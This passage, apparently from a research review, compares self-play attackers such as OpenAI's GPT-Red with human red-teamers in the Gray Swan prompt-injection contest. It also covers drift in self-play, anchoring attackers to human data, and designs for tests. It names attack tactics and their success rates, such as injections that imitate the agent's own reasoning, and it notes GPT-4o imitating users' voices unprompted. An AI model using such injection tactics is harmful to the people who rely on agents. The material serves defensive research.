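| **Always R** | 15% | 60% |
| **Always E** | 47% | 50% |
| **Equilibrium mix, 37.5% R** | 35% | 35% |
| **Compromise, 62.5% R** | 27% | 45% |

Once R is used more than 37.5% of the time, each further increase that prevents one more percentage point of human attacks adds 1.25 points to the worst-case failure rate. Which defence is better depends on who attacks. If a share $\alpha$ of attackers adapt and the rest behave like the people in the record, R fails $15+45\alpha$ per cent of the time, which is less than 35% as long as $\alpha$ is below about 44%. A developer who expects mostly unsophisticated misuse could reasonably prefer R.

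That preference is harder to defend over time, because the developer's choice affects what people do. Once R is in use, role-play succeeds 10% of the time and encoded text 60%, so people have a reason to switch. One person who discovers this can tell others, and the 15% may not last once they switch. However, the example assumes that self-play reaches an exact equilibrium, which training on language models does not guarantee. A real developer may have to choose between a defence that works well against known human attacks and one whose worst case is uncertain.

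### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI built a replica of the Gray Swan contest, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%.

The gap is large, but it's not clear what the 13% measures. OpenAI's paper compares average attack success rates, which suggests that the 13% is an average over individual human attacks. Such an average does not show what the best human attacker could do in each scenario, or what all of them could do together. The 13% cannot be the share of scenarios in which at least one contestant beat GPT-5.1 in the original contest. The benchmark of Dziemian and colleagues contains 109 successful attacks on that model, with at most nine from any scenario, so people must have succeeded in at least 13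 scenarios. That is at least 35%, even if GPT-5.1 faced all 37 scenarios of the main contest.

This contest's 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attacks that people submitted for judging, so the success rate depends heavily on the denominator. The second figure is close to OpenAI's 13%, but it covers all 13 models, so the match may be a coincidence.

The human red-teamers and GPT-Red also worked under different conditions. People could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, but they knew less than GPT-Red did about the models they attacked. The contest gave those models random names, while GPT-Red had trained against earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1. People also had to test variants by hand, without the programs and token probabilities often available to GPT-Red.

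Human participants also had limited time to attack GPT-5.1, which joined the contest only for its second main wave. It was the only model to receive fewer than about 9,000 attempts. Participants could choose among models and scenarios, so those competing for prizes might have spent their time on easier targets. OpenAI does not say how many queries GPT-Red used per scenario to reach 84%. A fair comparison could give both sides the same number of queries, the same working time or the same budget, and each choice might produce a different gap.

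The replica may also have differed from the contest in ways that affected the result. Gray Swan ran GPT-5.1 with its reasoning switched off and usually counted an attack as successful only if the final reply showed no sign of it. OpenAI does not mention either condition in its account of the comparison. If the replica did not require concealment, GPT-Red had an easier task than the contestants.

Part of GPT-Red's 71-point lead over people comes from being able to test its attacks, rather than from what it learned in self-play. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people did on average when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender, and much better when it could query the defender and revise. Training helped further, as GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of queries and also tended to make more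 of them.

Human contestants also used GPT-Red's best-known type of attack, imitating the agent's own reasoning in 13,878 attempts. These succeeded 4.3% of the time, the highest rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, compared with 3.2% overall. GPT-Red may owe its lead more to how long it keeps refining an attack than to original ideas. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, told MIT Technology Review that it is "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered".

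OpenAI warns that the result does not mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it has not explored. The contest could hardly have tested the ability to find these, since its organisers had already chosen the agent, the place for the injection and the harmful action, and left the attacker only to find wording that worked. A person testing a real product also has to notice that an attack is possible.

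The contest also gave each attack only one chance, with no conversation between attacker and agent. MIT Technology Review reports that GPT-Red is not very good at attacks that need a back-and-forth exchange, which human attackers would carry out with few problems. People might therefore do much better relative to GPT-Red in a test with several turns, but OpenAI has not published one.

### Replaying human attacks on GPT-5.6

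OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on the recorded human attacks from the contest, and the model resisted every one, although it had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. This is evidence that self-play can teach a defender more than how to beat one peculiar attacker.

The test is still much easier than facing the same people again. Nobody had written these attacks for GPT-5.6, and attacks on weaker models often fail against stronger ones, as the results for Opus 4.5 show. Many successful attacks also failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models.

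Some of the contest data may also have reached developers before they trained their next models. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says that laboratories receive the attacks on their own models and on open models to train defences, while Gray Swan holds back the rest. OpenAI lists the human attacks among its held-out tests, so it presumably did not train GPT-5.6 on those attacks. OpenAI does not say whether it trained the model on other attacks from the contest.

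Testing GPT-5.6 only with the recorded attacks would have revealed no failures, although GPT-Red could still find some. According to Dziemian and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that adaptive attackers can easily get past published defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that the need for adaptive testing is also a reason to keep running human contests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was a partner in the Gray Swan study. Over the three weeks of the contest, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off, so people had evidently not run out of attacks to find. The models did not change during the contest, so this does not show how quickly people would beat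 a defender that was learning from them.

### Drift away from real problems

An attacker trained by self-play can become very good at a task that has little value outside training. The clearest evidence comes from programming. In *Anchoring Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues trained one model to alternate between putting bugs into programs and fixing them. The only reward came from unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right results. As the model got better at fixing bugs, it also produced harder ones.

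The tests could show that a bug broke a program, but not that a programmer would plausibly make that mistake. The generated bugs could therefore become less like those found in practice, and the model then became better at repairing its own bugs but worse at repairing real ones.

Choi and colleagues corrected this with a small reference set of bugs. They gave the generator an extra reward for producing bugs similar to those in the set, measuring similarity on numerical representations of the code, and trained the fixer partly on the reference bugs. Compared with ordinary self-play, this anchored version raised the average repair rate by 7.2 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms, which implies an increase from about 29% to 36%. The rate doubled on errors in code written by language models, a gain of 11 points, but rose by only 3.4 points, or 7.1%, on bugs written by people.

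The result supports using realistic data more than using human data specifically, since the largest gain was on mistakes made by language models. Resisting attacks also differs from repairing code because attackers choose their inputs to defeat the model, whereas programmers make mistakes without trying to defeat a repair model. Training on a strange bug that never occurs in practice is therefore a waste of time, but an odd-looking attack that works and that an outsider could send is a real vulnerability, even if no person has thought of it yet.

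Drift is still harmful in red-teaming if the attacker relies on something outsiders cannot do, or if the defender trains so much on strange attacks that it becomes worse at resisting common ones. OpenAI's validity checks partly guard against the first problem, but they do not require attacks to resemble those that people use.

### Anchoring an attacker in human data

A developer could anchor an attacker by combining imitation with self-play. Let $h$ be a model trained to imitate human attacks and $u(a)$ the payoff of attack $a$ against the current defender. The attacker $\pi$ then maximises

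$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,h),$$

where the second term penalises departures from human behaviour. This is the drift penalty used in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, with the imitation model as the reference instead of the starting model. Its solution is

$$\pi(a)\propto h(a)\,e^{u(a)/\beta}.$$

In the earlier example, people use role-play 90% of the time. Against defender R, $u$ is 0.1 for role-play and 0.6 for encoded text. With $\beta=1$ the attacker uses encoded text 15% of the time, not much more than people do. With $\beta=0.25$ the share is 45%, and with $\beta=0.1$ it is 94%. A developer can therefore choose any point between imitating people and playing a best response to the defender by varying $\beta$. The main drawback of anchoring is that, under the formula, the attacker never uses an attack that people never use ($h(a)=0$), however well it would work.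 A real language model gives every text some probability, but the probability of such an attack may be too small for training to discover it.

Human data can also be used only at the start, with no penalty for moving away from them later. *MAGIC* first trains its attacker on examples of known rewriting strategies, and Ma and colleagues began with an attacker fine-tuned on adversarial dialogues. The attacker then does not have to discover familiar tactics by trial and error, though in *MAGIC* this initial training did not lower attack success on WildJailbreak.

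Another option, suggested by the method of Choi and colleagues, is to leave the attacker unconstrained and add recorded human attacks to the defender's training. The defender would keep practising against common attacks while the attacker looked for uncommon ones.

### Finding harms that the game does not score

In self-play, the judge applies a definition of failure that someone chose in advance. Human red-teamers can notice problems that the definition leaves out. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, whose speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An attacker rewarded for producing forbidden text would get no reward for finding this, and a model trained to imitate earlier attacks would have no example of it to learn from.

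OpenAI organises some of its human testing around this kind of discovery. It chooses outside testers for their knowledge of fields such as the natural sciences, regional politics or particular languages. It may give them an early model without safeguards to see what new risks the model's abilities create. After a campaign, OpenAI decides whether each problem breaks an existing policy or requires a new one, and it can turn the results into automated tests. In the game, these people help define the payoffs, which neither player can do.

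However, suitable red-teamers are becoming harder to find. OpenAI notes that as models become more capable, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Attacking an AI agent also takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, sees a shrinking pool of people both able and willing to attack frontier models. When Gray Swan ran its first contest in 2024, skilled participants usually broke even the best-protected models within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. The contest it launched in October 2026 offers $300,000 in prizes.

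Because of this shortage, developers may get the most from people by asking them for new ideas and leaving the repetitive work to models. OpenAI already does some of this by giving GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and asking it to find variations. OpenAI also finds that GPT-Red follows examples and general strategic advice well. Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers also supports this division of work, since the human attacks included strategies that Anvil's did not.

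### The missing comparison

None of these results directly compares self-play with imitation. OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people and with an untrained GPT-5.5, but not with an attacker trained to imitate the human attacks. The frozen attacker in *MAGIC* comes closer, but it did not learn from a record of what human red-teamers had done. Even if GPT-Red beats people, self-play may not beat imitation, because a model that writes human-like attacks can write thousands of them and keep the ones that work.

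A direct test would train three attackers from the same base model, with equal compute and equal access to the defender. One would imitate recorded human attacks, another would learn by self-play, and the third would begin with imitation and continue with self-play. Researchers would then train one new defender per attacker, each on the same number of attacks, and compare attack success at the same rate of over-refusal. The final tests would need both newly trained attackers and people who attack the finished defenders directly, because replaying old human attacks would favour the defender trained on imitations of them.
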